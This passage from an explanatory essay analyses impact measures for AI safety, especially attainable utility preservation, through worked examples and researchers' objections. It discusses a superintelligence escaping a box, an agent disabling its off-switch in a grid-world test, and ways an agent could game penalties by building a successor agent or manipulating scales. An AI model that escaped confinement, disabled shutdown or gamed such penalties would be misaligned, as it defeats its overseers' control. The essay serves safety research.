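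Turner calls this result "clearly trivial" and unrepresentative of how the agent would generally behave. The rule would block harmless actions, such as straightening a picture, as firmly as destructive ones, such as flattening a city. A reader of the post observed that a penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action, which would make the AI useless, would meet all but one of Turner's requirements for an impact measure.

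The discounted formula that Turner and his co-authors adopted the following year has no such rule, and its result is more worrying. Suppose an omnipotent agent has a single auxiliary goal, which pays 1 for every step that a certain forest is standing. If the agent does nothing, its action value for this goal is 10. If it obliterates the forest, its action value is 9.1, because it misses only one step of reward before it could restore the forest. Dividing the difference by 10 gives a penalty of 0.09, slightly less than the household robot's penalty of 0.10 for walking from the kitchen to the study. The penalty correctly measures the impact on the omnipotent agent, which has lost hardly anything. But we can learn very little from it about the impact on anyone who lived in the forest, which matters a great deal if we are relying on the penalty to protect them.

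### Short of omnipotence

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, argues for testing an AI design by supposing that the AI is omnipotent, even though no AI will be. Suppose NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program had a serious bug and was probably mishandling some more general case. Yudkowsky recommends that an AI pause whenever it gains an ability that its programmers have not yet approved.

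Turner's rule for a zero unit partly resembles this recommendation. He suggests in his post that the agent could signal when the rule has taken effect, so that its operators can take it offline. But the rule applies only when the unit is exactly zero. The underlying problem is that damage counts for less as the agent gets better at repairing it, and this already affects agents that are far from omnipotent.

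Physics probably keeps any real agent from reaching zero. Robertson and Prunkl argue that the second law of thermodynamics, which limits how much useful work an engine can extract from heat, is not just a result of human clumsiness. Scientists can now manipulate individual molecules, but this has not raised the maximum efficiency of engines. Part of their argument relies on Rolf Landauer's disputed principle that resetting one bit of information always produces a minimum amount of entropy. If they are right, even an extremely strong agent could not recover all the energy it used on a paperclip, so the unit of impact would stay above zero.

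In Turner's more realistic case, an agent has a solar system's worth of computronium, a hypothetical material arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The agent keeps recalculating its unit of impact, so Turner expects its penalties, measured in paperclips, to stay roughly the same. With the same budget as before, it might make several times as many paperclips by finding more efficient methods.

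This is plausible if the damage is mainly used-up energy, since making the paperclip uses energy too, but it is less convincing if the damage is broken things. Suppose the agent becomes so good at construction that it could quickly rebuild a city with the energy needed to make a few thousand paperclips. Flattening the city would then count as only a few thousand units of impact, even if the agent did not intend to rebuild it.

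### The superintelligence in a box

In 2020 Turner gave another example of an agent close to the limit. Some researchers have considered keeping a dangerous AI in a "box", a computer cut off from the world except for a narrow channel, such as text messages to its operators. Turner concluded from the debate about this idea that confining a superintelligence would barely lower its attainable utility, because it would probably find a way out, for instance by persuading someone to release it. If it could get out within ten steps and had a discount factor of 0.999, the box would reduce its attainable utility by at most about 1%. A simple program that had a goal in the outside world but could not work out how to escape would lose all of its attainable utility in the same box.

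Inside the box, the superintelligence has very few actions, perhaps only the choice of what text to send, but it plans so well that it keeps most of its attainable utility. Turner's claim assumes that the superintelligence can find a way out, whereas the person facing the soldiers would never have found the right twitches. This assumption about its abilities does not come from an experiment.

Turner then asked whether anything short of switching a superintelligence off would change its attainable utility by much. If not, a safety method that looks for large changes could miss small ones that matter a great deal to everyone else. He suggested that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an AI might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99, an increase less than a quarter as large, would probably involve taking power away from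 people.

To fix this, he proposed changing the scale again, dividing a change by how much the AI would lose by doing nothing for one step instead of by its total attainable utility. Suppose a superintelligence has an attainable utility of 0.99, would lose 0.001 by idling for one step, and could take an action that leaves it 0.001 better off than idling. Dividing by the total gives a penalty of about 0.001, which the AI could easily ignore, while dividing by the loss from idling gives a penalty of 1.

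## Whether an agent with perfect foresight can be impacted at all

An agent that can repair everything loses almost nothing from any event. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a similar difficulty about agents that can predict everything. If an agent has foreseen everything that will happen, nothing can change what it expects to achieve, so it is hard to see how anything could impact it. Turner had just written that he would not be very surprised if designers could stop a superintelligent agent from seeking power by penalising it for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. Shah replied that if the agent were perfectly optimal, there would be nothing to penalise. He repeated the point in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research.

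### The argument

1. An event has impact on an agent only if it changes the agent's belief about how much reward it can get.
2. In a deterministic world (one without chance events), an optimal agent that knows how the world works can calculate in advance everything that will happen as it carries out its plan.
3. Its belief about how much it can get therefore never changes while it follows the plan.
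4. So nothing it does has any impact on it.

The opening premise is close to Turner's claim in *Attainable Utility Theory* that an event feels like a big deal when it makes us revise our estimate of our prospects. The rest of the argument also applies to events the agent does not cause, because the agent would have foreseen those too.

Shah did not expect anyone to build a perfectly optimal agent, but researchers often design safety methods with one in mind, reasoning that a method that can restrain it should restrain anything weaker. An optimal agent that planned from the start to take over the planet would never find that its prospects had improved along the way.

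### Attainable utility and expected total return

We can test this with the household robot. It starts in the hall, two moves from the study, where it gets a reward of 1 per step. The door works, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows two quantities as the robot walks.

| Steps taken | Position | Attainable utility, $V^*_R$ | Expected total return, $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall | 8.1 | 8.1 |
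| 1 | Kitchen | 9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | Study | 10 | 8.1 |
| 3 | Study | 10 | 8.1 |

The expected total return is everything the robot has already collected plus everything it can still collect, all discounted to the moment it set out:

$$M_t = \sum_{u<t} \gamma^u r_u + \gamma^t\, V^*_R(s_t),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward at step $u$. In the kitchen this is $0.9 \times 9$, and on arrival in the study it is $0.81 \times 10$. One step later the robot has collected a reward worth 0.81 and can still collect $0.729 \times 10 = 7.29$, which again makes 8.1.

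So Shah's conclusion is true of the expected total return and false of attainable utility, which rises by 1.9 although the robot has learned nothing new. For an optimal agent in a deterministic world, the change in attainable utility over one step is

$$V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V^*_R(s') - R(s,a).$$

Attainable utility goes up because future rewards are now a step closer, and down because the agent has used up the reward it just received. If the study held a single reward of 10 instead of a steady supply, the robot's attainable utility would reach 10 as the robot entered and drop to 0 once it had collected the reward.

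People would not usually call either change a big deal. A hiker who has just eaten the sandwich she carried all morning no longer has lunch to look forward to, but she has not suffered a setback. The expected total return matches our sense of impact better here, because it stays constant when things go according to plan. But Shah's argument works for this quantity, which is a problem for Turner's theory.

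### Chance events

Now suppose the study door has a one in four chance of jamming while the robot walks from the hall to the kitchen. If it jams, the robot must go around through the garden, and its attainable utility in the kitchen will be 6.56 instead of 9. Its expected total return at the start is $0.9 \times (0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 6.56) \approx 7.55$. If the door holds, the expected return rises to 8.10, a gain of 0.55. If the door jams, it falls to 5.90, a loss of 1.65. The gain is three times as likely as the loss and a third as large, so the average change is zero.

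Turner pointed out that this is true in general. An optimal agent in a random world can have good or bad luck, but it can't expect its prospects to improve or worsen, because it would already have accounted for any change it expected. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper about planning extra power supplies for data centres, proves a version for continuous time. It shows that the expected total return does not drift under the best possible plan, but can drift down, never up, under any other plan, because the agent is wasting opportunities that the calculation had already counted.

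*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives an exact way to separate the two sources of change. The return an agent receives equals the value of its starting position, plus a term for each of its own actions (skill), plus a term for each thing the environment does by chance (luck). If two people pick lottery numbers and one wins a million dollars, their choices were equally good and the difference is luck. If we measure against the optimal policy, an optimal agent's skill terms are all zero, because it always does what the starting value assumed it would do. Its expected total return can then change only through luck, which is absent in a deterministic world.

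The agent's foresight matters more here than its planning. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) shows that, for an agent following any fixed policy, expected return has no drift exactly when the agent values each state correctly given how it will behave. Suppose the robot always waits one step in every room before moving on, and knows that it does. It expects to reach the study after four steps, for a total of 6.56. It could have had 8.1 without waiting, but its estimate never changes because it already accounts for the delays.

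### Foreseen losses

If the robot knows from the start that the door will jam, its expected total return is 5.90 in the hall and still 5.90 when it hears the lock fail. Without the fault, the total would have been 8.10. Turner's original formula compares what an agent can achieve with and without an event, so by this measure the fault lowers the robot's return by 2.20, whether or not the robot expected it.

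Victoria Krakovna, who has also worked on impact measures, objected to Shah's argument because "a change in my ability to get what I want" does not specify what to compare that ability with. Shah had compared it with the moment before, and other comparisons give different results. Shah answered that the moment before is the natural choice for finding out what people consider impactful, because the feeling of impact comes from new information. Turner agreed with Shah's reading of the theory, but added that the theory was only meant to describe when people feel impacted, not how to build an AI that has little impact on us.

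A prisoner who has known the date of her execution for years learns nothing new on the day, yet the execution clearly has an impact on her. Shah could reply that she felt the impact when the judge sentenced her. That is a reasonable answer for a person, who found out on a particular day. But an agent that has known everything from its first moment never finds out, so an account based on how impact feels implies that the event has no impact on it, while a comparison between having the event and not having it can still show an impact. The comparison seems the better guide to whether something bad has happened to the agent.

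Krakovna also persuaded Shah to put less weight on his argument as an objection to impact measures in general. Designers mainly want to limit an AI's impact on people, and people are often surprised, no matter how well the AI can predict its effects on them.

### Whether an agent already has the power it could gain

A reader asked Turner a related question: if an agent can become more able to achieve its goal, doesn't it already have that ability? Turner replied that being able to get a return of 10 from its present position is very different from having taken over the planet, with a return of 100 almost guaranteed.

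The reader has a point if $V^*$ is the measure of attainable utility. If the agent has a certain way to take over the planet within ten steps, its attainable utility at the start is at least $0.9^{10} \times 100 \approx 35$, not 10. Turner's contrast is much sharper if the takeover is uncertain. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success and delay does not matter. The agent's attainable utility is then 14.5 at the start, and becomes 100 if the takeover succeeds or 10 if it fails. The contrast is also sharp if the agent has not yet thought of the plan.

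Rob Miles asked much the same question after a talk by Turner (TurnTrout). An AI in a box seems to gain power when it gets out, but if it can already think of a good escape plan, perhaps it had that power all along. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. He said that an agent with consistent beliefs won't expect to gain power, and will see itself gaining power only when something surprises it, such as someone opening a box it had thought too hard to escape from.

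Turner later concluded that, in a sense, the agent always had the power and we merely come to realise it. This made him more pessimistic about formalising "don't gain power" cleanly, and he suspected that people use some untidy rule of thumb to judge whether someone else is becoming more powerful. Shah agreed, but suggested studying worlds with several agents. No agent there can be "larger" than its environment, since the environment contains others like it, so none can predict everything perfectly. That would make the puzzle less pressing for real agents, although a very good predictor could still come close to perfect foresight.

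### Measuring ability for other goals

One way to avoid the problem is to measure the agent's ability to achieve goals it is not pursuing, as AUP does with its auxiliary goals. Perfect foresight eliminates only the impact on the agent's own goal. If power means attainable utility averaged over many goals, even a perfect predictor can lose it by doing something irreversible. Shah once said in an interview that an agent with extremely good beliefs never gains or loses power, but he later corrected himself.

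Suppose the robot walks from the hall to the study as before, and we measure its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal of being in the hall. The expected total return for this goal starts at 10, then falls to 9.1 in the kitchen and 7.56 in the study. The robot foresaw these drops, but they still happen because its plan serves another goal.

However, *AI for AI* implies that an agent's expected total return for a goal cannot drift upwards, whatever the agent does, because $V^*$ already includes every gain within reach. If the auxiliary goal is to be in the study, and the robot is already going there for another reason, the figure stays at 8.1 throughout. So auxiliary goals alone reveal the power an agent gives up, but not the power it gains according to plan, which is what designers worry about most.

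The agent could also exploit the difference between its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals and its power in the ordinary sense. Stuart Armstrong, whose analysis the Alignment Newsletter summarises, described an agent that builds a second agent to pursue its real goal. The second agent commits to cancelling out any change in the first one's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, so the penalty stays near zero however powerful the pair becomes. This has not been much of a problem in simple test environments, and Turner told AXRP that a single auxiliary goal was enough for good results in fairly large environments.

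### Comparing with doing nothing

Impact measured against the inaction baseline includes planned gains, because the baseline compares the agent's plan with doing nothing, which the agent was never going to do. When the robot walks from the hall to the kitchen, its action value for being in the study is 8.1, compared with 7.29 if it stands still, a gain of 0.81. The next move gives a gain of 0.9, and both gains are the same whether or not the agent has perfect foresight.

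The baseline also separates one agent's impact from everything else that happens, as with the smashed cup and the flooded cellar, and Krakovna favoured it for that reason. Shah replied that comparing what other drivers do with what would happen if they did nothing means imagining them all falling unconscious at the wheel. That would cause crashes and an enormous traffic jam, so by this measure every driver has a huge impact on you simply by continuing to drive. Krakovna preferred to imagine that they had never left their garages. Shah objected that the imagined roads would then always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. Shah suggested comparing what the drivers do with what you expected them to do. This gives the intuitive answer, but Krakovna pointed out that people often have no definite expectation and that it would be hard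 to get one out of them. Shah accepted that nobody could easily turn this comparison into code.

Someone must also decide how long the imagined inaction lasts. If the robot in the kitchen goes straight to the study, its action value is 9. If it first stands still for ten steps, it can get only $0.9^{10} \times 9 \approx 3.14$. The measured gain from going at once is 5.86 with ten idle steps as the baseline, but 0.9 with one. Shah described such baselines as measuring the agent against "dumber" beliefs than it really has, and complained that they make no use of what the AI understands about its environment.

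In some environments there is no way to do nothing. On AXRP, Turner described a world shaped like a branching tree, where an agent must always move forward and closes off some options with every step. He thought a good default action would keep important options open, and suggested that in small, limited worlds the default could be whatever maximises the agent's power. Filan pointed out that in the real world this would mean accumulating resources, which does not sound much like inaction. An agent compared with that default would receive no penalty for accumulating resources itself, and Turner agreed that nobody should use that default in the real world.

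### Opportunities a person could notice

In reply to Shah's argument, Turner suggested that when we call someone powerful, we are thinking of the opportunities in their situation that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. On this view, a perfectly optimal AI that acquires a fortune gains power even if it always knew that it would, because a person in its place could do little before the money arrived and a great deal afterwards.

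In his talk as TurnTrout, Turner added that this explains what power could mean in a universe where everyone has only one possible course of action. We can still ask how well a given learning algorithm would do at various goals if it started from a given situation. In the earlier notation, the agent's attainable utility is $\mathrm{AU}(A,R,s,h)$, where $A$ is its own capabilities. Turner's proposal replaces $A$ with $B$, a reference agent that someone has to choose.

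Suppose a perfect planner is 20 moves from the control room of a power station, and we measure its power by the goal of being in that room, with a reward of 1 per step. Its expected total return for this goal is $0.9^{20} \times 10 \approx 1.22$, and stays at that value as the planner approaches the room. The table shows what happens if we replace the planner with agents that can search only a limited number of steps ahead.

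| Reference agent searches | AU with 20 moves left | First change from 0 | AU at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ahead | 0 | 5 moves left | 5.90 |
| 15 steps ahead | 0 | 15 moves left | 2.06 |
| 25 steps ahead | 1.22 | none, as it starts above 0 | – |

The planner does the same thing whichever reference agent is used to measure its power. With the weakest, it seems to have no power until it is five moves from the control room, and then suddenly has a lot. With the strongest, it has that much power from the beginning, its expected total return never changes, and Shah's problem arises again.

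A human-level reference agent would also miss opportunities that only the AI can use. If an AI found a flaw in every bank's software that no human could understand, a person in its place would be no better off, so the AI's measured power would not rise. This seems like a serious weakness in a measure meant to restrain a superintelligence, whose most dangerous opportunities may be ones that no human would notice.

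One reader of the talk proposed using the AI itself as the reference agent and asking how well it expects it would pursue various goals if given them. An AI about to step towards a button that would make it omnipotent could predict that it would keep going, so it would count the step as a large gain in power. But the reader saw a loophole. If the step also led towards the AI's ordinary task, the AI might expect to stop before reaching the button, and the step would seem harmless.

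Shah thought that relying on human judgement removed much of the proposal's appeal. Telling an AI to be nice, or to do what we mean, would also solve the problem if we knew how to make it obey. Power had looked more promising because we had some hope of defining it without mentioning humans. Turner answered that the proposal still does not depend on human values. This is true, but it does depend on a model of human abilities. Turner later said he had been defending the concept, and that its success should make us only slightly more confident in methods for controlling a superintelligence.

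A recent proposal accepts this dependence and applies it to the people whom the AI affects. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that AUP measures what actions foreclose from the AI's own perspective. They want an AI to measure how well humans can attain a wide range of possible goals, using a model of how people actually behave. For a person $h$ with goal $g$, the capability $C$ is 1 once the person has attained the goal. Before that it is

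$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big],$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor and the average assumes that $h$ acts as the model predicts. There is no maximum over policies, so plans that people would never think of do not count.

Suppose someone wants to get through a door locked with a four-digit keypad. The best possible policy is to type the right code at once, so with a discount factor of 0.9, $V^*$ is already 0.9, and it stays the same if an AI tells them the code. But if the model predicts that they will guess at random, one code per step, their capability is about 0.0009, and telling them the code raises it to 0.9.

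The result depends on the model. If the model assumed that the person could pick the lock in two steps, their capability would be 0.81 before they heard the code, and telling them would add only 0.09. A model can also be chosen for reasons besides accuracy. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives the AI a simple model of human decisions that is meant mainly to create the right incentives for the AI. For instance, to encourage the AI to make commitments, the model has people assume that the AI will do the worst thing its commitments allow. A promise from the AI then increases what people can achieve, even if the AI was always going to behave well.

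## When the agent itself becomes more capable

An agent can gain attainable utility while its surroundings stay the same. Someone who is locked out and learns to pick locks can now get through the same door. On Turner's definition, learning this skill has an impact on them, just as finding the key would. It also changes how much later events matter to them. For example, losing a key would matter less, because they could still pick the lock.

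### Learning to swim

The walker at the river wants to reach the far bank and can get there in 2 steps by the nearby footbridge. Suppose the walker learns to swim and the bridge collapses. It can still cross in 3 steps by swimming, so its attainable utility goes from 8.10 to 7.29, a net change of −0.81. How much each event contributed to this change depends on which happened first.

| Order of events | Impact of the collapse | Impact of learning to swim | Total |
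|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge collapses, then walker learns | −5.28 | +4.47 | −0.81 |
| Walker learns, then bridge collapses | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |

Suppose a barge hit the bridge and the walker wants compensation. The walker can claim 5.28 if the lesson came after the accident but only 0.81 if it came before, although the damage and the walker's final position are the same in both cases. So there is no single correct way to divide the total between the change in the world and the change in the agent.

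The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages each event's contribution over the possible orders. It assigns −3.04 to the collapse and +2.23 to the lesson. These add up to the right total, but the walker did not lose 3.04 or gain 2.23 in either history. Giving the total and the order of events seems more informative.

The zero in the table applies only to the goal of reaching the far bank. If the walker had wanted a ring from the bottom of the river, learning to swim would have had a large impact even with the bridge standing. Turner's measure of power averages over many goals, so it can increase when the agent gains an ability it has no use for yet.

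A new ability also makes comparisons of impact over time misleading. Suppose a flood washes the bridge away every spring and a crew rebuilds it every summer. The walker records a loss of 5.28 each spring until it learns to swim, and 0.81 each spring after that. Anyone who saw only these records would think the floods had become milder.

### Budgets and model versions

Operators can make a present-day AI agent more capable by changing a setting. Such an agent consists of a trained model, a scaffold (the surrounding program that lets the model run code and use tools) and a budget of tokens (chunks of text) that limits how much the model can process while it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose steadily as testers gave it more computation per task. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with larger budgets.

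Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set. AISI normally summarises a model's ability as the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability. Without the cap, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate this length.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models benefit more than older ones from a larger computing budget. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

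Raising the token cap can increase an agent's attainable utility for breaking into a server while hardly changing it for giving medical advice. A measure that tracked only medical advice would miss the change. And if designers choose a penalty by watching an agent work under a low token cap, they have tested it on a weaker agent than the one that will run after somebody raises the cap.

### Self-improvement

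In 2018 Turner conjectured that AUP would steeply penalise general self-improvement as soon as an AI understood the benefits. An improvement is worth making only if it increases the AI's abilities at some point during the period the AI is planning for. A general improvement increases the AI's ability to achieve almost every goal, and AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner expected the AI to make only the small, specific improvements that its task required.

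He acknowledged that he could not prove the conjecture, because his formalism had no proper way to represent an agent rewriting itself. He also mentioned a possible exception. An improvement that works only while the AI is pursuing its actual task under the penalty would leave its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals unchanged.

Turner expected AUP to be less reliable for weaker agents, which probably don't model the connections between their abilities to achieve different goals. For example, a simple program might correctly predict that a faster processor would help it sort files, without predicting that the processor would also help it play chess. AUP calculates the penalty from the program's own predictions, so it would count only the improvement in sorting. Turner thought the problem would disappear sometime before AI reached human level. But an AI might become able to improve itself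 before it can predict how many goals the improvement will help it achieve.

The penalty can also be small when the agent predicts well, at least under the discounted formula from 2019. Suppose the bridge has collapsed, a swimming lesson takes 4 steps, and reaching the far bank is an auxiliary goal. A perfect planner knows from the start that it could take the lesson and then swim, arriving after 7 steps. Its attainable utility is therefore already 4.78, and idling for one step would reduce it to 4.30. Each step of the lesson gets a scaled penalty of about 0.11, the same as a step of walking towards the far bank.

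The penalties for the four steps add up to 0.44, while the difference between a walker that can never swim and one that can is 4.47, or 158% of what the non-swimmer could achieve. With a discount factor of 0.996, the four penalties would add up to only about 0.016. An agent that foresaw no benefit from the lesson would get no penalty. So the conjecture depends heavily on which version of AUP we use.

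A penalty that did catch every gain in ability could stop an agent from learning what it needs for its task. One reader asked whether AUP would forbid an AI from reading a materials science textbook in order to invent a better solar cell, since knowledge is power. Turner replied that it depends on how much power the AI gains compared with other plans, because AUP weighs power against progress on the task and doesn't rule out every gain. He accepted that impact measures make an AI considerably less useful.

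### A unit that moves with the agent

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that a reward function's numbers have no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every reward, or adding 1 to each, leaves the goal the same. AUP therefore divides its penalty by a scale, and the choice of scale determines how the penalty changes as the agent becomes stronger.

The 2018 version measures penalties in paperclips, so an agent that becomes more capable keeps the same penalty budget and can do more with it. Suppose the budget is 1,000 units and each widget the agent makes adds 10 units of penalty, so it can make 100 widgets. If it learns a method that adds only 2 units per widget, it can make 500.

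The agent has an incentive to enlarge the unit, since this would make all its other actions look smaller. Turner therefore applied the same prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to have this effect. He also suggested estimating the impact of 50 similar small acts, taking the smallest estimate above zero as the unit, and keeping the smallest unit the agent has ever calculated. A capability gain could then shrink the unit permanently, even if the agent later lost the ability.

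These rules err on the side of caution. One reader asked how to tell which actions the agent expects to enlarge the unit, and thought that taking the smallest of 50 figures made the AI much more likely to be unable to do anything.

### Dividing by what the agent can already achieve

The 2019 version usually divides the penalty by $Q^*(s,\varnothing)$, which is what the agent could achieve if it did nothing for one step. This makes the penalty shrink as the agent grows stronger. Suppose attainable utility runs from 0 to 1. If an agent would have 0.5 after idling and its action gives it 0.6, the scaled penalty is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. If it would have 0.9 after idling and its action gives it 0.99, the scaled penalty is $0.09/0.9 = 0.1$. Turner considered the second gain more dangerous, but it gets half the penalty.

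The scaled penalty also depends on where the auxiliary reward's zero point is set. The household robot got a scaled penalty of $0.81/8.1 = 0.10$ for walking away from the hall. If its auxiliary goal gave 1 more reward at every step in every state, all its attainable utilities would rise by 10 and the penalty would fall to $0.81/18.1 \approx 0.045$, even though the goal and the walk would be the same. A reader pointed this out, and Turner agreed that the penalty is fully independent of such choices only if the scale is the difference between two action values, such as the penalty for some mild action.

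The scale he later proposed for a superintelligence, the loss from idling for one step, is of this kind. He called it the disadvantage of inaction:

$$V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing).$$

Suppose there is no chance involved and the reward at each step depends only on the current state. The best action and inaction then earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in the states they lead to, $s'$ and $s''$:

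$$V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing) = \gamma\big[V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s'')\big].$$

The change in attainable utility is the part in square brackets. Dividing it by the disadvantage of inaction gives $1/\gamma$, which is 1.004 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.996. If the best the agent could do was to go from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first case and from 0.9 to 0.99 in the second, both now score about 1.

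The new scale stops the penalty from shrinking because it measures a gain as a fraction of the best gain available, ignoring its absolute size. Going from 0.9 to 0.9001 would also score about 1 if that were the best available option. A reader pointed out that an agent might exploit this by first making a larger gain available. In an ordinary step where the best action gains 0.05, taking it incurs the full penalty. If the agent first arranges to have an action available that would gain 0.5, a gain of 0.05 incurs only a tenth of the penalty, so the agent might try to collect its gains at such moments. Turner answered that rewards would have an upper limit and that there should be a wide gap between reasonable plans and catastrophic ones.

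### Penalising an AI for getting better at its own task

The new scale was part of a larger revision. Because a superintelligent AI might game the auxiliary goals, Turner dropped them and used the main reward function $R$ for the penalty as well. He reasoned that an agent normally seeks power to do better at its own goal, so penalising increases in its ability to achieve that goal should remove the incentive.

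He made two more changes. The penalty now leaves out the reward the agent gets immediately, so that simply doing the task doesn't count as gaining power. It also ignores decreases in attainable utility, since a cautious agent will often pass up chances to improve its position. The result, which he numbered equation 5, was

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\!\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s'')\big],\; 0\Big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

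where $s'$ is the state after action $a$ and $s''$ is the state after doing nothing. If doing nothing is already the best action, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that leaving immediate reward out of the penalty is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue immediate reward. If an agent could do terrible damage in a single step and be rewarded for it immediately, the penalty would not count that reward.

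### The Correction test

Turner tested equation 5 in Correction, a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square. Its operators will shut it down on the way unless it disables its off-switch. With the older formula, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever the penalty weight $\lambda$ was 1 or less. With equation 5, it did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less.

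The old threshold of 1 came from the penalty for finishing the level. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that reaching the goal ends the level, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the whole scale, so the agent's reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent left the switch alone because finishing the level was no longer worth it, and the penalty for disabling the switch had almost no effect.

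Equation 5 penalises the agent for following the best route before it reaches the goal, but not for finishing. This is closer to what Turner wanted, but the penalty also applies to harmless routes. A threshold of one eighth is roughly what we would expect if the agent incurred a penalty of about $\lambda$ on each of eight steps towards a reward of 1.

The household robot's distance from the study affects whether it goes there. Under equation 5, with a discount factor of 0.9, each step towards the study incurs a penalty of $1.11\lambda$, and standing in the study incurs none. The robot goes to the study from two steps away if $\lambda$ is below 3.84, but from ten steps away only if $\lambda$ is below 0.48, even though a longer walk down an empty corridor is no more dangerous.

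### Choosing the weight before a capability gain

Turner proposed choosing $\lambda$ by starting with a high value, so that the AI does nothing, and slowly lowering it until the AI does something useful. He proved that the designers will reach a useful plan well before a catastrophic one if catastrophes have sufficiently higher impact scores than useful plans. He suggested that a factor of ten might be enough.

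The proof assumes that the available plans and their scores are fixed. Suppose an AI can do nothing, carry out a useful plan with utility 0.5 and impact 1, or carry out a catastrophic plan with utility 1 and impact 10. It chooses the option that maximizes utility minus $\lambda$ times impact. It prefers the useful plan to doing nothing once $\lambda$ falls below 0.5, and would switch to the catastrophic plan only below 0.056. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ to 0.4 and stops there seems to have a large margin of safety.

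Now suppose the AI becomes so good at repairing damage that the catastrophe's impact score falls from 10 to 2. At the same $\lambda$ of 0.4, the useful plan scores $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ and the catastrophe scores $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the AI now chooses the catastrophe. To prevent this, the designers would need to increase $\lambda$ before the AI gained the new ability, or choose a measure whose scores did not depend on that ability.

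### Shah's and Krakovna's objections

Rohin Shah analysed equation 5 for a deterministic environment where reward depends only on the state. If some action is always better than doing nothing, an agent that follows the best policy incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$ at every step, whether or not the policy gains much power. Shah concluded that the total penalty is infinite, so the agent could not follow the best policy indefinitely.

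His sum does not discount the penalties. If they are discounted at the same rate as the rewards, their total is finite, but a weaker version of his conclusion still holds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent can collect a total reward of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the penalties add up to $\lambda/(\gamma(1-\gamma))$. So whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\gamma$, following the best policy forever is worse than doing nothing, whatever the task.

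Shah also tried replacing the unusual denominator with a constant. If doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, and the agent never does worse than nothing, the agent in effect maximises

$$\sum_{i \ge 1} \gamma^i \big[R(s_i) - k\,V^*_R(s_i)\big]$$

for some constant $k$. It gets a penalty for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are for its goal. Shah thought this had more in common with satisficing (accepting any plan that is good enough) or quantilization (picking at random from the best few per cent of plans) than with measuring impact. If that was the aim, he preferred those methods because they are simpler.

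Shah also doubted that the underlying idea made sense, since optimising for something over time normally involves becoming better able to get it. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah said he understood those two prohibitions because Turner had named them, but was unsure what else would be prohibited. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. Turner had no ready answer, though he still felt there was a real distinction.

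Victoria Krakovna's main concern was that equation 5 sets the task and the penalty against each other. She expected the agent either to do nothing or to pursue its reward without restraint, depending on $\lambda$. The Correction result can't settle this, because an agent that leaves the switch alone never finishes the level. Krakovna suggested a test in which an AI could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while also taking over the world, or do nothing. A good method should lead the AI to put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, and not just to switch from doing nothing to taking over the world as $\lambda$ falls.

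She also gave an example in which equation 5 penalises the wrong thing. An AI's task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes it better at this, so it gets a penalty for reading. If it carelessly lets a virus escape and causes a pandemic, it gets no penalty, because the pandemic doesn't help it design viruses.

Some experimental evidence supports her concern about side effects. Turner and colleagues had tried using the main reward for the penalty in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which an AI should complete a task without disturbing certain patterns. The AI did about as much damage as one trained with no penalty. They used the older formula, but it and equation 5 both rely on the AI's ability to achieve its own goal. They found that changes in this ability did not correlate with side effects.

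Turner agreed that the method was wildly unsuitable for environments like SafeLife. He had designed it for superintelligent AI. He thought such an AI would avoid breaking vases as long as people had the power to punish it, and would do most of its damage by taking that power away. Krakovna was unconvinced because pandemics and accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone seizing power. Turner accepted that Shah and others had made good arguments against his specific equations, but remained slightly more optimistic about this approach for superintelligent AI.

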